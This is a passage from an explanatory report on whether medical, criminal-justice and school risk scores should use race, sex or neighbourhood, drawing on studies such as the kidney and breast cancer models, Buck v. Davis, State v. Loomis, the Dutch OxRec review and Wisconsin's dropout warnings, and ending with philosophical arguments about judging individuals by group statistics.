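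PREVENT also estimates a lower risk for most people, because the old equations overestimated it. In 2024 James Diao and colleagues projected that, if treatment thresholds stayed the same, about 14 million fewer American adults would take statins or qualify for them. Black adults would lose eligibility at a higher rate than White adults. Lowering the threshold could restore treatment to many of these people without adding race back to the equations.

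### Where removing race made scores less accurate

The clearest evidence against removal comes from breast cancer. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, studied a model that estimates a woman's risk of an advanced tumour over six years. Doctors can use it to decide whether she needs a mammogram every year instead of every two years, or an additional type of scan. The researchers fitted it with and without race to 3.3 million screening visits by 931,186 women. These are the results for annual screening, where "flagged" means that a woman's risk was intermediate or high:

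| | Black women, race included | Black women, race left out | Asian women, race included | Asian women, race left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cancers ÷ observed cancers | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Share of all women flagged | 58.5% | 24.1% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Share of women with advanced cancer flagged | 75.3% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 16.7% |

Without race, the model predicted only 61 advanced cancers for every 100 that occurred among Black women, and 128 for every 100 among Asian women. With race included, the predicted and actual numbers matched perfectly. This match is less informative than the errors without race, because a model of this kind with a separate term for each group will match each group's total in the data used to fit it.

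The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, hardly changed, falling from 0.682 with race to 0.677 without it. Among Black women alone, it rose slightly when race was removed, from 0.653 to 0.656. Including race can do little to improve the ranking of women of the same race, so a developer who looked only at the AUC could conclude that removing race was harmless.

Including race has a drawback for Black women too. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 Black women will develop an advanced tumour within six years, which is roughly the rate in the study. The model with race flags 5,850 women, including about 38 of the 50. Without race, it flags 2,410, including about 24. Including race therefore flags about 3,400 more women, 14 of whom will develop an advanced tumour, or about 250 more women flagged for each additional cancer. Kerlikowske and colleagues recommend keeping race in the model,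 but they didn't measure the harms of extra screening. Earlier studies they cite found nearly twice as many harms, such as false alarms and biopsies, with annual screening and additional scans.

Removing race from a lung cancer screening model could exclude people who would benefit from screening. One model estimates how many days of life a scan would add, based on a smoker's risk of dying of lung cancer and how long the smoker would otherwise live. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* found that a version without race underestimated Black people's risk of dying of lung cancer and how long Hispanic and Asian people would otherwise live. Both errors lead the model to underestimate the benefit of screening.

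Keeping race creates a different problem here, because a Black smoker can miss out on a scan if the model predicts an earlier death from another cause. The paper's solution is to keep the accurate estimates but disregard a group's shorter life expectancy where it would make someone ineligible. People who became eligible this way were expected to gain an average of 15.5 days of life from a scan, just under the threshold of 16.2. No group loses eligibility under this rule, though it may require more scans in total.

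Khor and colleagues' study of colorectal cancer, based on Kaiser Permanente records, had a more mixed result. Adding race improved calibration for Black patients, but better calibration does not guarantee a benefit. The researchers also checked how many recurrences the model would miss if doctors closely followed everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. They then combined missed recurrences and unnecessary follow-up into a measure of net benefit, expressed as a percentage of the maximum possible.

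| Group | Recurrences missed, race left out | Recurrences missed, race included | Net benefit, race left out | Net benefit, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

Adding race reduced the share of missed recurrences in every group except White patients, for whom the share more than doubled. The overall share stayed at about 7%. Net benefit fell slightly for Black patients because unnecessary follow-up rose from 65% to 75% of those whose cancer did not return. That rise outweighed the fall in missed recurrences, which was about one patient because only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence within three years. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely gave a higher net benefit (67.5%) than either model.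 Because these numbers are so small, the study is stronger evidence that calibration and benefit can diverge than that either model is better for a particular group.

### Why the results differ

The kidney equation made Black patients look healthier than White patients with the same blood tests, so they were less likely to qualify for help. In the breast cancer model, including race raises Black women's estimated risk, which brings them more screening. Someone who wants Black patients to get more care therefore has reason to remove race from the kidney equation and keep it in the breast cancer model. A calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean had a similar effect to the kidney equation. It gave Black and Hispanic women a lower estimated chance of success, which could discourage them from trying.

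The adjustments also rested on different kinds of evidence. The breast cancer model uses tumours that pathologists and cancer registries recorded, so the groups differ in the outcome that matters, though the comparison could still mislead if one group's cancers were more likely to go unrecorded. The kidney multiplier also reflected a difference that researchers had observed, but muscle was only a conjectured explanation, and the multiplier was the same for a bodybuilder and a frail old man. The evidence on lungs was weaker still, as Horsfall and colleagues trace a 13% adjustment to a 1974 study of asbestos workers that didn't properly account for differences in the men's living conditions.

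Even a real difference between racial groups is a poor reason to use race if doctors can measure the cause of the difference. Kidney function can be estimated from cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* describes equations that use cystatin C alone or with creatinine, and adding it brings the errors for Black and other patients closer together. Sitting height and waist size can account for some of the difference in lung function.

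Such substitutes don't always exist. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) first predicted diabetes from age and body mass index. Among Asian Americans whom this model gave a 1% risk, about 2% had the disease. The researchers then added waist size, family history, income, insurance, access to food and several other inputs, but the race-blind model was still miscalibrated. For breast cancer, Kerlikowske and colleagues suggest trying calcium deposits on mammograms, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation and AI image analysis. Removing race means accepting the errors in their table until someone shows that these inputs correct them.

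### How much a better estimate is worth

Coots and her co-authors argue that even large errors in a score may matter little. In the diabetes study, they assume that finding a case is worth 70 times the cost of screening someone, so screening makes sense above a risk of 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. If a screening costs $100 in money and time, finding a case is worth $7,000. An Asian American with a true risk of 2% and a race-blind score of 1% would not be screened, but the expected loss would be only 0.02 × $7,000 − $100, or $40, even though the score was half the true risk. Someone with a true risk of 10% would lose an expected $600 by not being screened, but their race-blind score would almost certainly be above the threshold.

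Adding race was worth about $1.50 per person, averaged over everyone, including the great majority whose recommendation stays the same. Asian Americans gained an average of nearly $8 and White Americans about $1.60, mostly by avoiding unnecessary tests. Black and Hispanic Americans gained almost nothing.

In their later study of three other diseases, Coots and colleagues count the benefit of treating or screening one person who has the disease or will develop it as one unit. They add up these benefits and subtract the burden of treating or screening everyone above the threshold.

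| Disease | Same recommendation with or without race | Net benefit of the race-blind score, per 10,000 people | Additional benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The additional benefit of using race is about 0.5% of the total for cardiovascular disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases. Even so, a gain of 2 units per 10,000 would be 20,000 units in a population of 100 million. Coots and colleagues argue that the gain may be too small to justify using race if doing so causes harms, such as making patients trust their doctors less.

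The result changes when care is scarce. If only the quarter of adults with the highest cardiovascular risk could get statins, using race would bring Black patients about 80 additional units per 10,000, compared with 533 from the race-blind score. Scarcity also helps explain why the kidney equation mattered so much, because there are never enough organs.

Removing race from a medical risk score can change many decisions. In Kerlikowske and colleagues' model, it reduced the share of Black women who were flagged by 34 percentage points, far more than the 3% of people whose recommendation changed in Coots and colleagues' breast cancer example. Coots and colleagues' model estimates the risk of any invasive breast cancer, to guide the use of preventive drugs, while Kerlikowske and colleagues' model estimates the risk of an advanced tumour, which is about twice as common in Black women as in White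 women. The argument that changed decisions have low stakes may not apply to the second model either, because it assumes a threshold where benefits and harms balance. Kerlikowske and colleagues flagged roughly the quarter of women with the highest scores, without working out whether that was the right threshold.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) also examine the consequences of decisions based on risk scores. They studied UTICalc, which estimates the risk that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. If the risk is 2% or more, the tool recommends collecting urine through a catheter, an uncomfortable procedure. A second model then uses the urine test results to inform the decision about antibiotics. The 2018 version used race and gave Black children a lower risk estimate. The 2022 version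 replaced race with the child's past infections and how long the fever had lasted.

The version without race was almost as accurate as the old one. Both caught about 95% of infections and correctly ruled out infection in about 35% of the children who didn't have one. The new version also came closer to catching the same share of infections in Black children as in others. Of the 112 Black children in the comparison, it newly recommended a catheter for 27 and no longer recommended one for 7. Of the 180 other children, it newly recommended one for 8 and no longer recommended one for 35.

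To see whether this helped, Anderson and colleagues drew a decision tree, a diagram of every choice and chance event from the catheter to the final outcome. They valued each outcome by what an insurer or patient might pay, and weighted that value by the outcome's probability. The average value was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one, which is practically no change. They conclude that removing race made the predictions fairer but not the outcomes.

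The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The gap in average value between Black and other children fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068. The paper calls this change statistically insignificant (p = 0.44), but it also reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 for a change of 0.0083, which would normally make the change significant. The values are also based mainly on costs, which may greatly understate the harm of a missed infection to a child. The study does show that fairness tests on predictions aren't enough, because dozens of children can get a different recommendation while the average outcome stays the same.

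### How far removal has gone

More and more specialties and institutions are giving up race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). In the Philadelphia area, twelve health systems dropped race from four tools: the kidney equation, lung tests, the calculator for birth after a caesarean and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list after the kidney change, and that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023.

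Progress elsewhere has been slower. A New York City coalition, CERCA, reported after its first years that seven health systems had removed race from one of its three priority formulas. In California, race-based tools remain in records systems, laboratories and guidelines, and nobody keeps a consistent inventory of them, according to the health foundation CHCF. CHCF blames the division of responsibility among doctors, software vendors, specialist societies and insurers, who each control part of the system. An official from New York's health department told the National Academies that taking race out had been harder than putting it in, because it means changing software, medical practice and teaching.

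Official advice has also become more cautious about removing race everywhere. In 2024 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed the evidence and concluded that the benefits and risks depend on the clinical setting. A panel of 14 experts and stakeholders produced guidance, called GUIDE, that warns against removing race before checking what a tool is for. It distinguishes scores that help a patient and doctor decide together from scores that ration care. Accuracy for each group is the main concern in shared decisions, but when care is rationed, an accurate score can still distribute scarce organs in a way that people consider unfair.

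Some tools may stop using race because nobody collects it any more. In July 2025 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, stopped asking for race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one for patients starting dialysis for kidney failure. Medicare rates dialysis centres by comparing their patients' deaths with the number predicted by a model that has used race. The model predicted fewer deaths among Black patients than among otherwise similar White patients. If it predicted 15 deaths at a hypothetical centre with race and 18 without it, a centre with 17 deaths would move from worse than expected to better than expected, even though its care had not changed.

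Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026) describes a simulation of removing race from the calculations, using records from 6,895 centres. Of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients, 27% moved into a better rating category. About 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. Medicare has not yet decided how to calculate future ratings. If it simply leaves race out, patients and doctors who use the ratings to choose a centre could mistake a higher rating caused by the new formula for better care.

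## What happens when crime and school risk scores use race, sex or neighbourhood?

Doctors used race openly in their formulas for decades, but American courts have been much less willing to use it to predict crime. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which an expert had told a jury that the defendant's race made him more likely to be violent.

### Race as evidence of future danger

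Duane Buck killed two people in Houston in 1995. Under Texas law, the jury could sentence him to death only if it unanimously found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that he was likely to commit violence in the future. His own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who thought Buck was unlikely to be dangerous. But Quijano's report, which the jurors consulted during their deliberations, contained the entry "Race. Black: Increased probability" (Midpage, *Buck v. Davis*, 2017). When the prosecutor asked about it, Quijano testified that being Black "increases the future dangerousness for various complicated reasons" (KPBS, 2017), and the jury sentenced Buck to death.

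Texas later identified six cases in which Quijano had testified and agreed to new sentencing in all except Buck's, according to Justia's *Buck v. Davis* (2017). The Supreme Court ruled for Buck by six votes to two, holding that his lawyer had failed him by presenting Quijano's evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts said, "Our laws punish people for what they do, not for who they are," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court, citing racial bias, reopens the case of Texas death row* (2017). Later that year, Buck received a life sentence under a plea agreement.

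The ruling was about a lawyer's mistake, so it did not set rules for risk scores. But Roberts's reasoning does not depend on whether Quijano's statistic was accurate. Buck's violence had arisen in romantic relationships, and a life sentence would make another such relationship unlikely. Roberts contrasted this with the one thing that would never change, that "Buck would always be black," as quoted in The New York Times.

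The statistic was also poor evidence. Quijano compared racial groups as a whole, but the jurors already knew Buck's record and the circumstances of his crime. Knowing his race could have improved their forecast only if, among men with similar records and crimes, Black men were more violent in prison than White men.

### Why Wisconsin accepted a score that used sex

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a year before *Buck*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in a risk score. A judge had ruled out probation for Eric Loomis partly because of his COMPAS scores, and Loomis argued that the tool's use of his sex violated his right to due process. The court replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that left out sex would be less accurate for both, and that greater accuracy benefits defendants as well as courts. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's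 sex.

Using sex makes a risk score more accurate if men and women with the same record differ in risk. Suppose that 40% of the men and 20% of the women with a certain record reoffend, and that 80% of the people with that record are men. A score that ignores sex gives everyone with that record a 36% risk. This is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women, so ignoring sex mostly harms the smaller group.

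But the argument doesn't support every way of using sex, and the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Loomis said it was one of the factors that raised or lowered the score. The state said the tool assessed men and women in the same way, then compared each person with others of the same sex. These methods can have opposite effects. Suppose the riskiest tenth of women have at least a 40% chance of reoffending, and the riskiest tenth of men at least 60%. If scores from 1 to 10 show a person's rank within their own sex, a woman with a 45% risk gets a 10, while a man with the same risk gets a lower score. A judge who read the two scores as measures of risk would be too harsh on the woman. The court approved the use of sex without settling which method the tool used.

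It did limit what judges could do with the score. They may use it to help decide whether someone could live safely in the community, but they must not treat it as the deciding factor or use it to set the severity of a sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn the judge that the developer keeps the formula secret, that nobody had yet finished validating the tool on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

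The court's argument for using sex would apply equally to race. If Black and White people with the same record reoffend at different rates, a score that ignores race is inaccurate for both groups. Yet hardly anyone proposes including race in American sentencing scores. *Predictive Power at What Cost* (Jabri, 2019) quotes the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who described "a general consensus that using race would be unconstitutional".

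One possible reason for treating race and sex differently is the quality of the evidence. Both sides in *Loomis* accepted that men reoffend more, whereas a racial gap in arrests may partly reflect where the police patrol. This is a good reason to be careful with race, but the difference is one of degree, since police may also treat men and women differently. Another possible reason is that a sex-specific score usually lowers women's scores and raises men's, and courts have not historically treated men as inferior. A race-specific score does not always raise the scores of the group with the worse history of mistreatment, though people often assume it would.

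### When a score gets access to race

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, tested what happens when a score uses race. They studied 67,784 Black and White people under federal supervision after a conviction. The sample was matched, which means that the researchers chose Black and White people who resembled each other in other ways. They started from the federal government's Post Conviction Risk Assessment and compared three ways of reducing bias in a prediction of arrest for a violent crime:

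- leaving race out;
- "blinding" the score to the effects of race, so that other inputs can't stand in for it;
- giving the algorithm access to race.

The versions were about equally good at ranking people by risk, with an AUC of 0.71 or 0.72.

They differed much more in how closely their scores correlated with race, with correlations from 0.00 to 0.21. If the two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.21 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% at a correlation of zero. An agency could therefore greatly change how its scores relate to race without making them noticeably worse at ranking people.

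The versions also differed in how they balanced equal predictive values against equal false positive rates. Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that access to race can give the best calibration and the smallest imbalance in error rates. This is compatible with the proofs that the two goals conflict, because a score that does badly on both can still improve on both.

Suppose that 20% of Black people and 20% of White people under supervision are later arrested for violence, but that the Black people have longer records because police stopped them more often when they were young. A race-blind model scores people with the same record alike, so it gives Black people an average score of 24% and White people 16%. A model that includes race can give a Black person a lower score than a White person with the same record, and both averages become 20%. Calibration improves, and fewer Black people who would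 not be arrested for violence get a high score.

This works so well because the groups in the example have equal base rates. Where base rates differ, more accurate scores can widen the gap in false positives. In Yang and Dobbie's New York data, Black men missed court slightly more often than White men with the same inputs, so a race-aware score would have released fewer Black men. Matching may also have made the two groups in the federal study more alike than they are among everyone under supervision. An agency would have to run the comparison on its own population before deciding that including race helps.

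### The federal prison score

PATTERN, the risk score for people in US federal prisons, shows that the direction can depend on the outcome being predicted. Purves and Davis (2022), in *Criminal justice algorithms*, describe it as a centrepiece of the First Step Act, which Congress passed in 2018 with support from both parties. Prisoners earn credits by taking part in programmes meant to reduce reoffending, and those whose scores are low enough can use the credits to leave prison earlier. PATTERN has separate formulas for men and women but does not use race.

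In January 2020, the Justice Department removed two inputs because of concerns about racial bias. They were the person's age at first conviction and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence. Both depend partly on how police and judges had treated the person before. For example, people can surrender voluntarily only if they are free at the time.

In a review published in December 2021, the department still found large racial differences. PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with White prisoners, and underpredicted violent reoffending for some minority groups. In the department's sample, 7% of Black people were rated minimum risk, compared with 21% of White people. The department also found errors in how the tool assigned points, and in 2022 it introduced a corrected version, 1.3, with new boundaries between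 the risk levels.

A group is overpredicted when it reoffends less often than its scores predict. Adding race to the general score would lower the scores of overpredicted groups, and some of their members could leave prison earlier. Adding it to the violence score would raise the scores of underpredicted groups. Making the scores as accurate as possible would require both changes, which a ban on using race would prevent. Purves and Davis argue that a tool can be race-neutral without being race-blind. Their argument fits the general score well, but it is harder to persuade people to accept it for the violence score, where using race would keep more people from minority groups in prison.

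### Where a defendant lives

Unlike race, neighbourhood appears in several crime scores. Jabri examined how much it adds to prediction, using COMPAS scores and court records from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 to 2016. She matched each defendant's address to a census tract, a small area for which the census publishes figures on race and poverty.

She found that differences between tracts accounted for only 3.7% to 6.7% of the variation in scores that her models could explain. But they accounted for 19.2% to 23.9% of the average gap between Black and White defendants, and for 9.2% to 18.6% of the gap between defendants who used a public defender and those who didn't. Neighbourhood explains more of the racial gap because Black and White people in the county tend to live in different places.

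She then trained her own models to predict reoffending with and without the tract data. Adding the data changed the share of correct predictions by between −0.03 and +0.04 percentage points. It also made the models overpredict reoffending more often for Black and poor defendants, and less often for White and better-off ones.

Adding a predictor can widen the gap between groups' scores without improving the forecast if the model's other inputs already contain most of the same information. A defendant's past arrests, for example, may already contain what his address would indicate about his chance of another arrest. Adding the address can still change his score, because the model splits the weight between the two.

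Jabri's evidence is stronger on accuracy than on how COMPAS works. The developer would not tell her which inputs the recidivism score uses. The COMPAS questionnaire asks about crime and gangs in the neighbourhood, but it also asks about friends and drug use, and those answers may differ between tracts. Some of the gap that she attributes to neighbourhood may come from the answers about friends and drug use. If so, deleting only the questions about where people live would not shrink the gap by a fifth.

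### The Dutch probation score

The Dutch government has since faced the same question. The three Dutch probation services use a tool called OxRec to estimate whether suspects and convicted people will reoffend, and their staff advise prosecutors and judges partly on the result. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year. The national justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published a critical review, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, in February 2026.

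OxRec's developers built it on data about people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, and its inputs included whether a person had a migration background. The Dutch services considered the use of this input direct discrimination. They kept the formula but gave everyone 30.75% of the points for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. This is the averaging method that Pope and Sydnor proposed, but with the Swedish average instead of a Dutch one.

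Two other inputs remained, the person's income and a score for their neighbourhood. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because many people with a migration background live in the same areas. The probation services answered that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister said the neighbourhood score selected people by socioeconomic status. The inspectorate points out that neither explained why the score would not also stand in for ethnicity.

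The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent watchdog, classes both inputs as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an agency may use such inputs only if they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. The probation services had never compared OxRec with a version that left the two inputs out. They had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the estimated probability by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The inspectorate argued that an input with so little effect probably doesn't improve the tool much.

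A difference of two percentage points can still matter to someone near a category boundary. OxRec rates the risk of general reoffending as medium from 30% and high from 50%, so a person rated medium at 49% in one neighbourhood could be rated high at 51% in another. A training podcast for staff gave the example of a score one or two points below medium, and suggested that being this close could be a reason for staff to adjust their own judgement.

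The inspectorate also criticised the averaging, saying that it causes errors for individuals and that the proper way to drop an input is to retrain the model without it. That is good advice for accuracy, but if migration background does predict reoffending, retraining without it would make neighbourhood and income stronger proxies for it than they are now. Retraining on Dutch data that include migration background, and then averaging it out, would avoid strengthening those proxies.

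The tool had bigger problems than its use of neighbourhood. Since 2018, the software had swapped the formulas for people in prison and people outside it. It also gave too little weight to drug problems. The inspectorate estimated that these and other faults had put people in the wrong category for general reoffending about 21% of the time, usually one that was too low. It calculated this from all the possible combinations of answers, so the share of real people affected could be higher or lower.

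Nobody knows how much the errors influenced the advice. Staff reached the same risk category as OxRec in 78% of cases, but they might have done so without it. However, the software showed them its result immediately before asking for their own conclusion, and the podcast told them that their judgement alone was no more reliable than tossing a coin.

The probation services stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. Staff now use a structured questionnaire, along with steps such as asking a colleague for a second opinion. The state secretary for justice told parliament that the services intended to bring the tool back after repairing it, and would first investigate whether using neighbourhood and income leads to discrimination (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). The government later told parliament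 that using the two inputs can be justified under strict conditions (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

Removing these variables might make the scores less accurate. In *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022), one of whom helped develop OxRec, blame the uneven performance of existing tools partly on the exclusion of important background predictors. Jabri's results suggest that neighbourhood may not be an important predictor, but she studied only one American county. The Dutch services could use years of their own records to compare scores with and without these variables.

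### Does every forecast repeat the past?

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the law professor Sandra Mayson (2019) argues that racial disparity in risk scores comes from the event being predicted, so arguments about which inputs to allow miss the main problem. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. A model learns which traits accompanied arrest in old records and assumes that they will do so in future. If Black people in those records were arrested more often, an accurate model will predict more arrests for Black people, whichever inputs it uses. Deleting inputs therefore can't remove the disparity without making the predictions worse.

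She also objects to adjusting the results to make up for biased arrest records. She argues that since nobody usually knows how much each group really offends, the correction only replaces the data with a picture the designer prefers.

The choice of inputs can achieve more than Mayson suggests, although she is right that it can't erase an unequal past. In Jabri's data, leaving out neighbourhood would have barely reduced accuracy. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's, the correlation between score and race could fall from 0.21 to zero while the AUC changed by no more than 0.01. Their matched sample may have removed some of the inequality Mayson has in mind, and a similar AUC doesn't guarantee equally good calibration. Even so, some of the racial gap in a score can come from inputs that add very little to the forecast, and an agency can remove that part with little loss of accuracy.

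Mayson expects judges' predictions to be just as unequal as an algorithm's, because judges also predict from experience, and their experience comes from the same unequal past. She argues that an algorithm reflects that past more clearly than a judge does, so having judges decide without scores, as critics often want, would only make the inequality harder to see.

Her reply is convincing as a warning against assuming that people are fairer. *Verdachten met zwakkere sociaaleconomische positie krijgen hogere straffen*, published in June 2026 by the Dutch government research centre WODC, reports that defendants in a weaker socioeconomic position get heavier sentences on average. It adds that this isn't necessarily unlawful, because Dutch judges may take personal circumstances into account, but that the factors add up to a structural disadvantage. Many of these judges had received probation advice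 based partly on OxRec, so they were not working entirely without scores. The finding still shows that a human decision at the end of the process doesn't remove the inequality.

Whether judges would be just as unequal without risk scores has to be tested with data, and the answer may differ between courts. The probation services could use the Dutch pause to study this by comparing their advice on similar people before and after February 2026.

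One advantage of scores is that outsiders can check them. The inspectorate found the swapped formulas by reading the code and could rerun the calculation correctly, whereas the state secretary told parliament that nobody can reconstruct what the staff would have advised with correct scores. But a single software mistake affected cases throughout the country for seven years, and no individual judge's mistake could have reached as widely.

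Mayson proposes changing how courts respond to predictions. Courts should first decide which risks matter, such as serious violence, and should not detain anyone based on a risk they can't measure without racial distortion. Where they can measure it, they should respond with support whenever possible. A mistaken high score does less harm if it leads to housing or treatment instead of detention, and that support may also reduce the inequality reflected in the data used to train the next model.

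### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools use risk scores mainly to offer support. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, introduced in 2012, estimates how likely younger students are to finish high school on time. Its inputs have included race and family income as well as attendance, discipline and test scores. Teachers see which students the system labels high-risk and can arrange extra help.

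The news site The Markup investigated the system in 2023 and reported that the state's own analysis had found a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. A false alarm is much less serious here than in court, since the student may just get unneeded tutoring. But labelling a student as at risk can also lower a teacher's expectations, and if the school has no help to offer, the student gets no benefit from the label.

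In the same year, Juan Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings had helped, using nearly ten years of data, in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The scores sorted students accurately by risk. To measure their effect, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label. These students have almost the same estimated risk, so if the label brings useful help, graduation rates should jump at the cutoff. The results were compatible with either an increase of a few per cent or no improvement.

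This method mainly measures the effect on students near the cutoff, and it can't distinguish a useless warning from a useful one that the school ignored. Even so, the result is weak evidence of success for a system the state had run for a decade. Schools can't learn how to prevent dropout from a forecast of who will drop out, even an accurate one.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They proposed choosing whom to help using only information about students' schools and districts. They argued that, because students who are likely to drop out are concentrated in certain schools, this would direct help just as efficiently, even if the individual predictions were very accurate and the help worked.

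Suppose a state has ten schools with 100 students each. In two of them, 40 students will not graduate on time, and in each of the other eight, 5 will not. If the state can pay for 200 places in a support programme, it can offer them to everyone in the two struggling schools and reach 80 of the 120 students who need help. An individual score would have to be quite accurate to find many more than 80 with the same number of places, and the state would also have to pay for the system and train teachers to use it. But targeting the two schools gives nothing to the 40 students who need help in the other eight. If the students who need help were spread more evenly across schools, individual scores would have a clearer advantage.

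Wisconsin's schools are heavily segregated, so choosing struggling schools for the programme would still indirectly use information about students' race, much as choosing by postcode would. But every student in a chosen school would get the same offer, and no teacher would see a warning based partly on a particular child's race.

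## Is it wrong to judge a person by the statistics of a group?

Suppose two students have the same marks and attendance, and a model warns their school only about the Black student, because Black students with such records drop out more often. Many people would object even if the forecast were accurate. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with judging the student this way. Some of their arguments apply only to traits such as race, while others also apply to age or income. Most are weaker when a high score leads to help for the person.

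### Treating people as individuals

The most familiar objection is that we should judge people as individuals. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of an ambitious, well-qualified woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. If an employer turns her down because other women leave, she might answer, "Don't judge me by my group!"

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended many group generalisations in a 2003 book, arguing that all prediction relies on them. An employer who looks at an applicant's degree is relying on how other people with that degree have performed. A glowing reference is useful only because people with such references usually do well. On this view, what we call individual evidence is also evidence about a group, only a narrower one.

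The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the demand to treat people as individuals can still be meaningful. He proposed in 2011 that, roughly, we meet this demand when we use all the relevant information we can reasonably get about them. Suppose that 10% of tenants in group B and 5% in group A fall behind with the rent, but that among tenants with a steady job and a good reference, 2% do in both groups. A landlord who rejects everyone in group B without asking about jobs or references fails this test.

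But suppose that, among tenants with a steady job and a good reference, the figures for the two races are 3% and 2%. Race then adds information, so by this standard a landlord who ignores it treats applicants less individually. Anyone who thinks he should ignore it needs another argument. The standard is more useful as a reason to seek better information about the individual. For example, a clinic that can measure a patient's sitting height has less justification for using race to assess lung function.

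### What people cannot control

Another argument is that people should answer only for what they control, and nobody chooses their race. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, point out that this would rule out nearly every score that courts use to predict reoffending. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, uses age as one of its twelve inputs. A developer could build a score from controllable facts alone, such as a person's marital status and offences, but Davies and Douglas know of no widely used tool that does so.

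The principle has some appeal even where race plays no part. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, imagines a prisoner called Brett, whose father and older brother are also in prison. If crime in the family predicts reoffending, a parole board could keep Brett in prison longer partly because of what his relatives did, and many people would find that unfair. Yet hardly anyone objects when a doctor offers a patient a scan because of her age or her mother's cancer, although she can't control those either.

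The difference is that Brett loses something and the patient gains. When a score is used to help people, their lack of control is, if anything, a reason to help them. The principle is most convincing for punishment, which is supposed to respond to what a person has done, and less so for decisions that only manage risk. Health officials, for example, may quarantine people who could not have avoided an infection. Age also differs from race because most people are young and later old. A rule that burdens the young therefore affects nearly everyone for a while, whereas a rule that burdens one race affects the same people all their lives.

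### Does using race demean people?

Hellman has long argued that discrimination can be wrong because it demeans people, which roughly means treating them as having lower standing than others. She thinks openly classifying people by race or sex is more likely to demean them than applying a neutral rule that happens to burden one group.

On this kind of view, an act can be disrespectful whatever the person intends. Davies and Douglas compare this to buying something. If Marilyn hands over money and the shopkeeper lets her take some chocolate, she has bought it, whatever she believes she has done. Similarly, an act's history and how people reasonably understand it can make it insulting. The witness who told Duane Buck's jury that being Black made Buck more dangerous was repeating an old stereotype to people deciding whether Buck should die. It made no difference that Buck's own lawyer had called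 the witness.

The argument is weaker when the score brings help. A doctor who tells a Black patient that Black women have more advanced breast tumours, and offers her a scan every year, isn't ranking her below anyone. But help does not always remove the problem. According to the AMA's *Call race-based algorithms what they are*, race-based algorithms reinforce "racial essentialism", the belief that races differ by nature. Lung formulas were meant to help doctors diagnose disease, yet they used an adjustment that slavery's defenders had once presented as proof of inferiority. Much therefore depends on whether the doctor explains that nobody fully knows why the risk is higher and that unequal care may be one reason, or lets the patient think her race itself is the cause.

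Stigma and humiliation differ from demeaning treatment because they depend on what people know. Davies and Douglas note that people are less likely to feel humiliated by profiling if they don't know about it. This is a poor argument for secrecy, since the public could never examine or challenge secret profiling.

### Acting on the effects of injustice

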